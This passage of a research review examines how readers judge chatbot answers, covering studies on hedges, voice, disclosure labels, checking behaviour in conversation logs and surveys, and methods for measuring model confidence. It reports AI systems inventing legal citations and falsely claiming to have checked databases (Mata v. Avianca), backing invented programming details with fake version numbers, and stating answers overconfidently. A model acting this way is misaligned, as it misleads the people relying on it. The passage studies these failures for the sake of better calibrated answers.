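But this is a simulation, since nobody read a series of answers with matched hedges. People who did might learn to rely on the hedges more, or might stop noticing them after seeing many. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data, which makes the result look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one.

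The hedged explanations also differed in more than their hedges, because the researchers had asked the model to explain why it was unsure. One short explanation of the cart question said the model was unsure about velocity, then gave linear momentum as the correct answer. That contradiction would lower readers' confidence even without the hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead reworded their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. The AUCs after matching were 0.68 and 0.69, so such contradictions don't seem to account for the improvement.

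Participants who judged exam answers also had to choose an answer themselves, and matching made no difference to this choice. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model, scoring 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5 and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reader can learn from a hedge that the answer "velocity" may be wrong, but she still has to know some physics to pick a better option. Being able to look the answer up would help her more.

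### A voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of having a chatbot read its answers aloud. In the experiment, 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic female voice. The answers were the same for everyone apart from the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

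People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, though less consistently when the answers were about medication or careers. They also rated the chatbot as more humanlike, but by less than one point on a 25-point scale. Hearing the voice did not change how trustworthy they found the chatbot overall or whether they said they would check the information elsewhere.

The word "I" had no overall effect on perceived accuracy. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase, but without a reason to expect opposite effects for the two topics, it is safer to conclude that the pronoun matters very little.

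The experiment did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it cannot show whether the voice made people worse at telling them apart or only more trusting overall. There is some reason to expect worse judgment, because listeners in the quiz experiments on human speech could use pauses and rising pitch to tell when speakers were unsure. Text-to-speech software reads an invented date as smoothly as a real one, so listeners don't get these cues.

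### Chatbot, encyclopedia or forum

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared accurate and inaccurate text in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. In two experiments with 1,222 people in total, they presented the same passages as a Wikipedia article, a video of ChatGPT typing its reply, or a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking. Half of the passages each person saw contained several mistakes. Some were factual, but people could spot others without background knowledge, such as the advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it won't notice you.

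In both experiments, participants were worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones when they heard them from Alexa than when they read them as an encyclopedia article. They also did worse with ChatGPT than with the article in the second experiment, but in the first the difference could easily have been chance. The effects were fairly small, and removing the brand names made no difference.

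Participants found passages more credible when they found them easier to understand. But this does not explain why chatbot answers seemed more credible, because participants rated Alexa the hardest to understand and still believed it more than the encyclopedia. They felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they used Alexa or ChatGPT. This might explain the extra credibility, but Anderl and colleagues warn that they did not vary this feeling and so cannot say it was the cause.

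After participants had rated all the passages, Anderl and colleagues asked them how much they trusted each kind of source in general. Participants reported trusting online encyclopedias most, yet the same words had just received higher credibility ratings when a chatbot or voice assistant delivered them than when an online encyclopedia did. People's stated trust in chatbots may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will treat a particular answer.

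Another possible explanation for the ChatGPT result is that a video of text appearing on a screen may be harder to reread than a still page. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, avoided this problem by using only still images. They showed 405 people in Poland, mostly women and many of them students, two true and two false health claims as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Participants rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5.

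| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format hardly affected how credible participants found the true claims, but they found the false ones more credible in the chat than in the article, and most credible on the forum. AI alone therefore can't explain the difference. The conversational format may explain it, although the forum post also carried a username that suggested health expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons. The study used only two false claims, one promoting urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication, so other false claims might give a different pattern. Participants who often used chatbots rated the ChatGPT versions no differently from those who rarely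 did.

### Warmth and the impression of a mind

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. People trusted a model more the warmer and more competent it seemed, and the better it seemed to understand what they were thinking. A model that seemed competent was not necessarily right more often. The result fits Maynard's suggestion that a warm manner encourages trust, but it does not show that warmth makes people believe false answers.

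Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found no sign that people who think a chatbot has feelings follow its advice more. They should do so if warmth works by making a chatbot seem like a person. The researchers asked 410 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of various mental states, from planning and reasoning to hope and guilt. The same people answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population, and could change each answer after seeing what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen.

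People who considered ChatGPT intelligent took its advice more often, and those who thought it could have emotions took it slightly less often. People who thought it might be conscious said they trusted it more in general but did not take its advice more often, another case where stated trust did not match behavior. These are all correlations, since the researchers did not try to change what anyone believed about ChatGPT's mind.

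The advice attributed to ChatGPT came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. Those who received it were right 63% of the time both before and after seeing it. They had disagreed with the advice on 39% of questions and changed their minds on 58% of those. Each question offered only two countries, so one side was right in every disagreement, and a person who always knew which side to believe would have been right about 82% of the time. The participants gained nothing because they could not tell good advice from bad, though they saw only the name of a country, with no explanation to judge it by.

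Participants did not become more cautious during the task either. They accepted 57% of conflicting advice in the first half and 60% in the second, and those who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to take it. The task apparently gave no feedback on which country was larger, so participants had little chance to learn how good their adviser was.

### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

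*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found that readers reported more trust in a text when they knew that AI had written it. The 69 participants had some training in machine learning or related subjects, and most held or were working towards a doctorate. They read summaries of machine-learning papers. The researchers had written some of the summaries, a language model had edited others, and a model had written the rest from scratch. Half of the participants knew which kind they were reading, and half had to guess.

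On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the AI-edited summaries was 0.28 among readers who were guessing the author and 0.83 among those who knew. The averages were 0.38 and 0.78 for human-written summaries, and 0.51 and 0.54 for summaries written entirely by AI. If disclosure raised trust, it did so mainly where a person had been involved in the writing. This is uncertain, because Akpinar and colleagues tested whether each average differed from zero and did not directly test whether readers who knew the author gave higher ratings than those who were guessing.

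The experts who had to guess were right 35 times out of 98, slightly more than the 33 or so expected from random guessing. They identified only three of the 33 fully AI-written summaries and thought 20 were written entirely by humans. One reader praised an AI-written summary as the work of "a well educated researcher", which is the mistake Magnus expects when a program writes in the style of an expert. Another blamed AI for the complicated phrases in a summary that a person had written.

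Most of the earlier research that Akpinar and colleagues review suggests the opposite. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. In other studies, readers preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from, and liked identical texts better when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI".

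These findings conflict less than they seem to. A manager who admits that a chatbot wrote her email may look lazy, but a researcher who has a model tidy up her summary is still responsible for the research. In Rae's study, a label saying that the author had used AI did not change how much readers trusted the quality of the text, but it made the author seem less qualified. Readers were also comparing different things, because the experts who saw no labels already suspected that AI had helped with everything, and a label could reassure them.

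A reader can't tell from any of this which AI answers are wrong. A label that lowers her confidence in every answer by the same amount does not change her AUC, much like a standing notice that chatbots make mistakes.

### Newer models and rarer errors

Steyvers and colleagues tested only models from before 2025. The two 2026 experiments with false claims or AI-written summaries don't test newer models either, because Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero prepared their own texts and Akpinar and colleagues used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The AUC of 0.59 therefore reflects how people read answers from older models, and could be too high or too low for the chatbots of 2026.

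Greater accuracy might make the remaining errors harder to notice if models lose their obvious mistakes first. In the tests with impossible programming requests, the largest models supported their inventions with version numbers and quotations from manuals, which would probably fool more readers than vague inventions. But the models that hallucinated least also hedged more often when they hallucinated, and a hedge makes an error easier to notice. The experiments here can't settle the question. A proper test would give readers wrong answers from an older and a newer model to the same questions, mixed with right answers.

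Rarer errors could lead readers to stop checking answers, even if each error is as noticeable as before. Suppose a reader becomes suspicious of 50% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones (an AUC of 0.59). Out of 1,000 answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, she suspects 392, of which 200 are wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, she suspects 329, of which only 25 are wrong. She is much better off overall, since she now overlooks 25 errors instead of 200. But when she looks up a suspicious answer, it is right about 12 times out of 13, and after a few weeks she may well stop looking.

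### Quizzes and everyday questions

Outside schoolwork, people mostly ask chatbots about their own problems, such as a rash, a lease or a spreadsheet, and they often know things that bear on the answer. A tenant may notice that a chatbot has assumed the wrong kind of contract. But someone worried about a rash may want to believe a reassuring answer. Trivia and exam questions leave out both influences, so real readers could judge reliability better or worse than an AUC of 0.59 suggests. Steyvers and colleagues also note that their results may not carry over to longer, open-ended questions.

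Participants in these experiments received a fixed $5 or $8 and lost nothing by being wrong, which may have made them careless. But the researchers also asked them after every answer how likely it was to be right, a question few people ask themselves when they use a chatbot at work. This may have made participants more alert than ordinary readers, in which case the results overstate how well people judge AI answers.

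Whether participants could look things up matters most for what the results mean in practice. Steyvers and colleagues told people judging trivia answers not to search for them, and Anderl and colleagues excluded 44 of the 600 people they recruited for their first experiment because they had checked facts online. Both decisions make sense if the aim is to measure what readers can learn from the text itself. But a reader with poor judgement who checks everything important may come to less harm than one with good judgement who checks nothing. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' experiment said they would be more likely to check answers about health and medication than about travel or careers, which would be a sensible way to divide their effort if they did it.

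## Conversation records, interviews and surveys

Most reading leaves no trace, so it is hard to find out whether people check AI answers as often as they say they would. Researchers have looked at what people type back to chatbots and which links they click, and have asked people about their habits. People report more checking than the records show, but the surveys and the records seldom cover the same people or products.

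### Replies that question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from two collections. ShareChat contains publicly shared conversations, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to take part. The latest conversations date from October 2025.

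A language model followed written rules to sort the replies into four groups. Biswas and Lin illustrate them with a chatbot that says applications close on Friday, according to an agency's official notice.

- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence or confirmation, as in "Where does it say that?"
- **Challenging:** the user disputes the answer or offers another one, as in "The notice says Monday". It doesn't matter who is right.
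- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer made no claim that the user could check, or the reply did not engage with it.

A reply that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as a challenge. About three-quarters of the pairs (368,644) qualified, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of those.

Some of this apparent vigilance probably has little to do with reading. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code and gets an error message will naturally report it, and the report counts as a challenge. The analysis also leaves out every answer that got no reply, so someone who reads an answer, believes it and closes the window isn't counted. People may also share a conversation because the chatbot said something ridiculous, and the rate was higher in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%).

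Other omissions have the opposite effect. A user who silently doubts the Friday deadline, checks it on the agency's website and finds it correct will probably move on to her next question. In the record, she appears to have accepted the deadline, like a user who never thought about it.

One person reviewed samples of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of those for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

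A larger gap is that the records don't include whether each answer was right. If users question correct answers as often as wrong ones, questioning 28.7% of answers gives them little protection against errors. This is a real possibility, since readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can't be confirmed from the conversations.

### Authorities without links

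Phrases that appeal to an outside authority, such as "research suggests", appeared in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, while web addresses appeared in only 1.33%.

The true ratio is probably smaller. When a reviewer looked at about 20 answers that the software had flagged for invoking an authority, only two-thirds did, which would bring the ratio down to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations also omit sources that users may have seen on screen. Perplexity is a search tool known for listing its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the collection contain a web address. Biswas and Lin also searched the source lists that are stored separately in some of its records, but still found no source for about 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite one.

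Answers that mentioned research were also hardly more likely than others to include a web address (correlation 0.03). A human author who writes "studies show" usually has a study in mind, and a reader can ask which one, whereas a language model may produce the phrase without basing it on any study.

### Hedges, refusals and visible reasoning

Biswas and Lin then examined whether users were more likely to question answers with certain features. They report relative risk ratios (RRRs). For hedges and checking, the ratio is:

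RRR = [P(check | hedge) / P(accept | hedge)] ÷ [P(check | no hedge) / P(accept | no hedge)]

If users check 100 unhedged answers for every 1,000 they accept, an RRR of 1.10 means they check 110 hedged answers for every 1,000 they accept. An RRR of 1 would mean no difference. The statistical model adjusts for the topic, the kind of request, the length of the answer, its place in the conversation and the chatbot that wrote it.

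| Feature of the answer | RRR for checking (95% interval) | RRR for challenging (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (0.84–1.11) | 1.08 (1.05–1.11) |
| Appeal to an authority | 1.18 (1.04–1.35) | 1.07 (1.04–1.10) |
| Visible reasoning | 1.21 (0.90–1.63) | 1.28 (1.24–1.33) |
| Refusal | 1.83 (1.59–2.10) | 2.09 (1.82–2.39) |
| Web address | 1.73 (1.51–1.99) | 1.86 (1.68–2.07) |

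(Few answers contained web addresses, so the last row uses a coarser adjustment for the chatbot.)

Users questioned hedged answers only slightly more than others. This is consistent with the experiments in which "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, because a reader can become less confident without typing anything. The software also counted expressions as mild as "may be" as hedges, and the reviewer found that more than a quarter of the supposed hedges in a small sample weren't hedges. Such errors tend to hide a real association between hedging and questioning.

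Hedges were the only feature clearly associated more with checking than with challenging, and the difference was small. It was larger in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where the ratio was 1.08 for checking and 0.86 for challenging. Perhaps a user who reads that a fault "may be" due to an old driver asks how to confirm it and sees less reason to argue.

Refusals had the highest ratios, but users who have just been refused have an obvious reason to object, whether or not they doubt the chatbot's facts. In conversations that began with a request for information, the ratio for challenging after a refusal was 2.93.

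Some chatbots also display their reasoning, a text that works through the problem before the answer. In ShareChat, users checked and challenged such answers more often, with ratios of 1.32 for checking and 1.50 for challenging. In WildChat, the ratios were 0.99 and 0.86, so users checked these answers about as often and challenged them less. The two collections differ in their users, their chatbots and what they preserve, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

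None of these ratios shows that a feature caused the reply. For example, it is more likely that users who already doubt an answer ask for a source, get a link and keep arguing than that web addresses make people suspicious. A chatbot may also hedge more on difficult questions, where users would have more to ask anyway.

The wording of an answer was a poor guide to what the user would do next. Biswas and Lin predicted users' replies from features of the answers alone with an AUC of only 0.55. Predictions based on the opening topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation were slightly better, at 0.59.

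### Users who question nearly everything

Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying answers, users questioned at least about 71% of the answers. Conversations about technical problems reached this level nearly three times as often as conversations about writing (14.0% against 5.2%). This difference is unsurprising, since broken code is easier to notice than dull writing.

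Users were more likely to challenge a chatbot's answer if they had challenged the previous one, mostly because challenges were more frequent throughout some conversations than others. Right after challenging an answer, users challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one, a gap of about 25 points. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, a gap of 18 points remained, so the order of events accounts for only about six points. This is not a clean test of whether catching a mistake makes people more careful, because users may challenge correct answers.

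Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) similarly studied users of the company's chatbot, Claude. Researchers took 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and had Claude record whether users did things such as checking facts or asking it to explain its reasoning. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but evaluated less. They were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format than users in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

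People may ask fewer questions about work that looks finished, which would fit the experiments in which longer explanations made readers more confident. Anthropic offers two other explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, or people may test them elsewhere, for instance by running the code. Testing elsewhere seems likely for software but less likely for a report.

Anthropic also found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined its work over several messages, and it advises people to keep the conversation going. The advice may be good, but the comparison doesn't show that it works, because a user who sends more messages has more chances to question something, and asking Claude to explain itself is one way of not settling for the first response.

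### What people say about checking

Conversation records don't show what people do outside the chat, so researchers have to ask. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) collected written answers to mostly open-ended questions about ChatGPT from 192 people, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland. Five never used such tools. Of the rest, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. People probably can't know whether they have missed a hallucination, as one of the unsure acknowledged: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

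About half of participants (49%) said hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some participants lost trust during the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that after seeing it, they felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given. Others had adjusted their trust to the stakes. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be harmless, but "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

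Among respondents, 38% said they always checked what ChatGPT told them, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. Some selective checkers said they checked when an answer mattered, such as for a university essay. This is sensible and doesn't require skill at spotting errors. Others checked when an answer seemed wrong or strange. That works only if wrong answers tend to seem strange, but the ones that cause trouble often seem normal.

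Ryser and colleagues nevertheless recommend that people use their intuition, especially when they cannot verify an answer. They acknowledge that intuition can produce unwarranted confidence, but their survey cannot measure how often it does. Participants could describe only the hallucinations they had noticed, so someone whose intuition caught three false answers and missed thirty would remember it as reliable.

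The 38% is also hard to take literally. Ryser and colleagues found that some participants who said they always verified ChatGPT's output also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. Perhaps they did not think of a summary as something to verify, though a summary can misstate its source.

Larger surveys seem to show much less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. They also cite a survey by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, though, 62% checked selectively or never, so they too relied on at least some answers without checking them. If the 66% includes everyone who did so at least some of the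 time, the two figures are close.

### Sources that few people open

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. These summaries normally link to their sources, so readers can check a summary with a single click.

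The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, the data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, and people clicked a source inside the AI summary 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. The summaries may not be the only reason for this difference, because Google may show them more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

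People describe themselves as more diligent. The Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, bases its *Digital News Report* on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 42% of respondents who use chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is roughly 4% of all respondents, since about 10% get news from chatbots in a given week. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives only the 4% figure and concludes that almost nobody clicks, but that figure is low mainly because most respondents don't get news from chatbots.

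If the 42% clicked through on only half of their answers and everyone else never did, users would open a source for 21% of answers, far above the 1% that Pew recorded. Some of the gap must come from comparing chatbots with search summaries, and news with searches of every kind. A person who looks up the height of a mountain has less reason to open a source than one who reads about a war. But people probably also overestimate how often they check. Measuring by how much would require browsing records from chatbot users who had also answered the survey.

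People also click links for reasons other than checking. Of the chatbot users who clicked through, 44% said they wanted to verify something, 43% wanted to learn about the source, and 51% were looking for more detail. Pew's 1% could therefore overstate how often people use the links to verify a summary. It also excludes anyone who checked a summary by running another search or asking a colleague.

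### Who trusts AI answers

Of the Reuters Institute's respondents, 20% said they trusted news from chatbots, against 37% who trusted most news. The 20% figure mostly reflects people who don't use chatbots for news, 17% of whom trusted them, compared with 44% of those who do. In Britain, 6% trusted chatbots' answers, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

Using a chatbot may build trust, because most of its answers are good and its mistakes often go unnoticed. But people who already distrust chatbots are less likely to start using them. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, most adults who did not use chatbots gave possible inaccuracies as a reason, though lack of interest was a more common major reason. A single survey can't separate these explanations or show whether 44% is too high, since that depends on how often the answers are right.

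Some people may turn to AI because they distrust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, such as wanting to know the year the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each, students chose one of five guides: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose adults most often (35%), then AI (28%) and peers (25%). AI was the most common choice mainly for factual questions, and students who chose it tended to have reported less trust in people.

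The evidence for deferred trust is thin. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas analysed three situations in which students preferred AI, and their models predicted who would choose it with AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.63. Some of the result also follows from the study's design, because students had to pick one of five guides. A student who distrusts adults, peers and priests has only the two machines left, so she would be more likely to choose AI even if she thought no better of it than her classmates did. On average, the students trusted adults and peers more than AI, so the results don't suggest much of a general move away from human advice.

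### A check that failed

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned the two lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them had doubts and asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. ChatGPT responded with an unsupported appeal to authority, claiming to have consulted legal databases. Under Biswas and Lin's rules, the lawyer's question would count as checking, so a record of the conversation would show a user who questioned an answer, even though he put the question to the source he doubted.

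Invented citations still reach the courts, which are unusually good at exposing them because the other side's lawyers have a professional reason to look up every case and the judge can do the same. But a count of court cases would include only the inventions that someone caught. If a tenant quotes an invented ruling in a letter to her landlord, she and the landlord may never learn that it doesn't exist.

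## Measurements of how well models can state their own confidence

A tenant might look up an invented ruling before quoting it if the chatbot said it was unsure the ruling existed. Such a hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. To produce it, a developer has to measure something about the model that correlates with error, then express that measurement in the text. Researchers mostly use four methods to take this measurement.

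### Probabilities of the answer

The most direct method uses the probabilities the model computes for its next token, such as those of the letters A to D on a multiple-choice question. This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities. It also works badly for free text, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "2001", "in 2001" and "He finished in 2001", so each wording has a lower probability than the answer itself. Even on a multiple-choice question, a chat model may begin with "Certainly" instead of a letter.

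Post-training also distorts models' confidence numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six freely downloadable models before and after post-training. On a large set of exam questions, post-training and the usual chat format together raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But the average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and for the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models, from 0.06 to 0.42.

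The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports results on 2,487 questions from US medical exams. Models often put nearly all their probability on the option they chose when it was right, but frequently spread their probability over several options when their choice was wrong.

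### Asking whether an answer is true

For short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues used a method called P(True), which measures the probability a model gives to "true" when it judges a proposed answer. This avoids the problem that an answer can be worded in many ways, because the model chooses between only two replies. A variant called P(IK), for "I know", measures the model's confidence before it answers. Both methods still require access to the model's probabilities.

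Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, treats neither score as a probability until someone has corrected it against questions with known answers. If answers that score 0.9 are right 70% of the time, a score of 0.9 should count as 0.7. But a correction based on one set of questions may not suit another, and a developer can't know in advance what users will ask.

### Agreement between repeated answers

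Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, each time telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of these dates would have little reason to doubt it, but the three together show that the model has no stable answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this kind of hallucination confabulation.

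Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested in a 2024 paper, turns the idea into a number:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting it choose its tokens partly at random.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "2001" and "He finished in 2001" fall together. Another language model can do this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
3. Find the share pₖ of answers in each group and compute H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

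Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If eight agree and the other two agree on something else, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. (The full version also weights answers by their probabilities, but simple counting works without access to them.)

The method requires generating several answers instead of one and then grouping them. It also misses any mistake that the model repeats. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and every reply was 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. If every reply had been 2, the entropy would have been 0, the same as for a fact the model always gets right. High entropy can also mislead, since a request to name any Nobel laureate has many correct answers.

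Yona and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Most of the other methods they reviewed scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

### Asking for a percentage

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100, but in older models the number carried very little information. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* reports that 12 models gave an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Four of the 12 were more confident when wrong. GPT-4o was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%, and its averages for right and wrong answers were only five points apart. On the US medical exam questions, models mostly gave multiples of five above 80, whether or not they were right.

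Ulmer and colleagues think the confidence percentages that models state partly imitate training text. In the text they examined, "100%" appeared unusually often in newspapers, where people were declaring themselves certain, and "50%" was more common in books and on Reddit than in scientific papers. They also gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied drastically between settings, with errors of up to 44%, and question difficulty can't explain the variation because the questions were identical.

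Ulmer and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer, express their confidence better, even though some hallucinate more.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own, an effect the researchers call ownership bias. They showed models a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

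| Method | Extra confidence in "own" answers, six open models | Extra confidence in "own" answers, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

For each question, the researchers had the open models rate all four options separately. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the user's suggestions, and from about 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own answers.

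Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in this test the researchers attributed all four options to it, including ones it would never have picked. The bias also appeared on questions without listed options, where it averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, leading a model to rate the user's answer higher.

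The proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This reduced average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. A reader can try something similar by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking whether it is right. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real was asking it to judge its own answers, which is when models tend to be more overconfident, although nobody has tested that model for the bias. Presenting the answer as the user's makes the model less overconfident, but it doesn't give the model any new information about the case.

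### Turning confidence into words

Even an accurate measure of a model's confidence doesn't help readers if the text doesn't reflect it. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

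Models overstate their confidence partly because post-training passes on people's preference for confident answers. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores.

A hedge is faithful if it expresses as much doubt as the model's own confidence warrants. To measure this, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim in an answer. Decisiveness is how certain the claim sounds, as rated by a language model that has seen some examples. Confidence comes from the model being tested, for instance from how often it gives a conflicting answer when asked again. In its simplest form, the score is:

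Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Simply averaging how well the wording of each claim matches the model's confidence gives too high a score to a model that is usually confident and states everything flatly. Suppose a model has a confidence of 1 in nine claims and 0.2 in the tenth, and states all ten flatly. It scores 0.92, although it gave no warning about the only doubtful claim. Researchers therefore group claims by confidence first and give each group equal weight. The nine confident claims then score 1 and the doubtful one scores 0.2, for an average of 0.6. A score of 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. Yona and colleagues found that current models score between 0.5 and 0.7.

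*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) points out that faithfulness differs from ordinary calibration because it compares the wording with the model's confidence rather than with the facts. *MetaFaith* (2025) measures the two separately for this reason.

A good hedge should also indicate what is uncertain, which a single confidence score can't do. A reader told "It depends which Kalai you mean" needs to clarify the question, while a reader told "I'm not sure of the year" needs to check a library catalogue.

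### Whether a faithful hedge is sincere

Yona and colleagues compare faithful wording to honesty, and the comparison makes sense. A hearer can learn what a sincere speaker thinks from her words, and a reader could similarly learn from a faithful hedge how stable the model's answer is. Without the hedge, the reader could find this out only by asking repeatedly. The hedge therefore does a job similar to that of sincerity, without requiring the machine to have a mind.

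A faithful hedge would be just as useful to the reader even if a chatbot has no beliefs for its words to match, as Magnus would object. That objection is a reason not to call the chatbot sincere. It is harder to decide what the words should be faithful to. A model could assign a probability of 0.95 to option C, give it a P(True) of 0.7 and output "60%" when asked for a number. Because of ownership bias, even one method can give two different values for the same answer. Yona and colleagues use agreement between repeated answers, which at least has a clear meaning, but a model that is faithful by this measure may be unfaithful by another.

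A model could also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its confidence. Yona and colleagues regard this as imitation, and a person who did the same would hardly be sincere. But models make more mistakes about obscure people, so these hedges would still help readers somewhat, because readers need hedges to appear where errors are more likely, whether or not they reflect the model's confidence.

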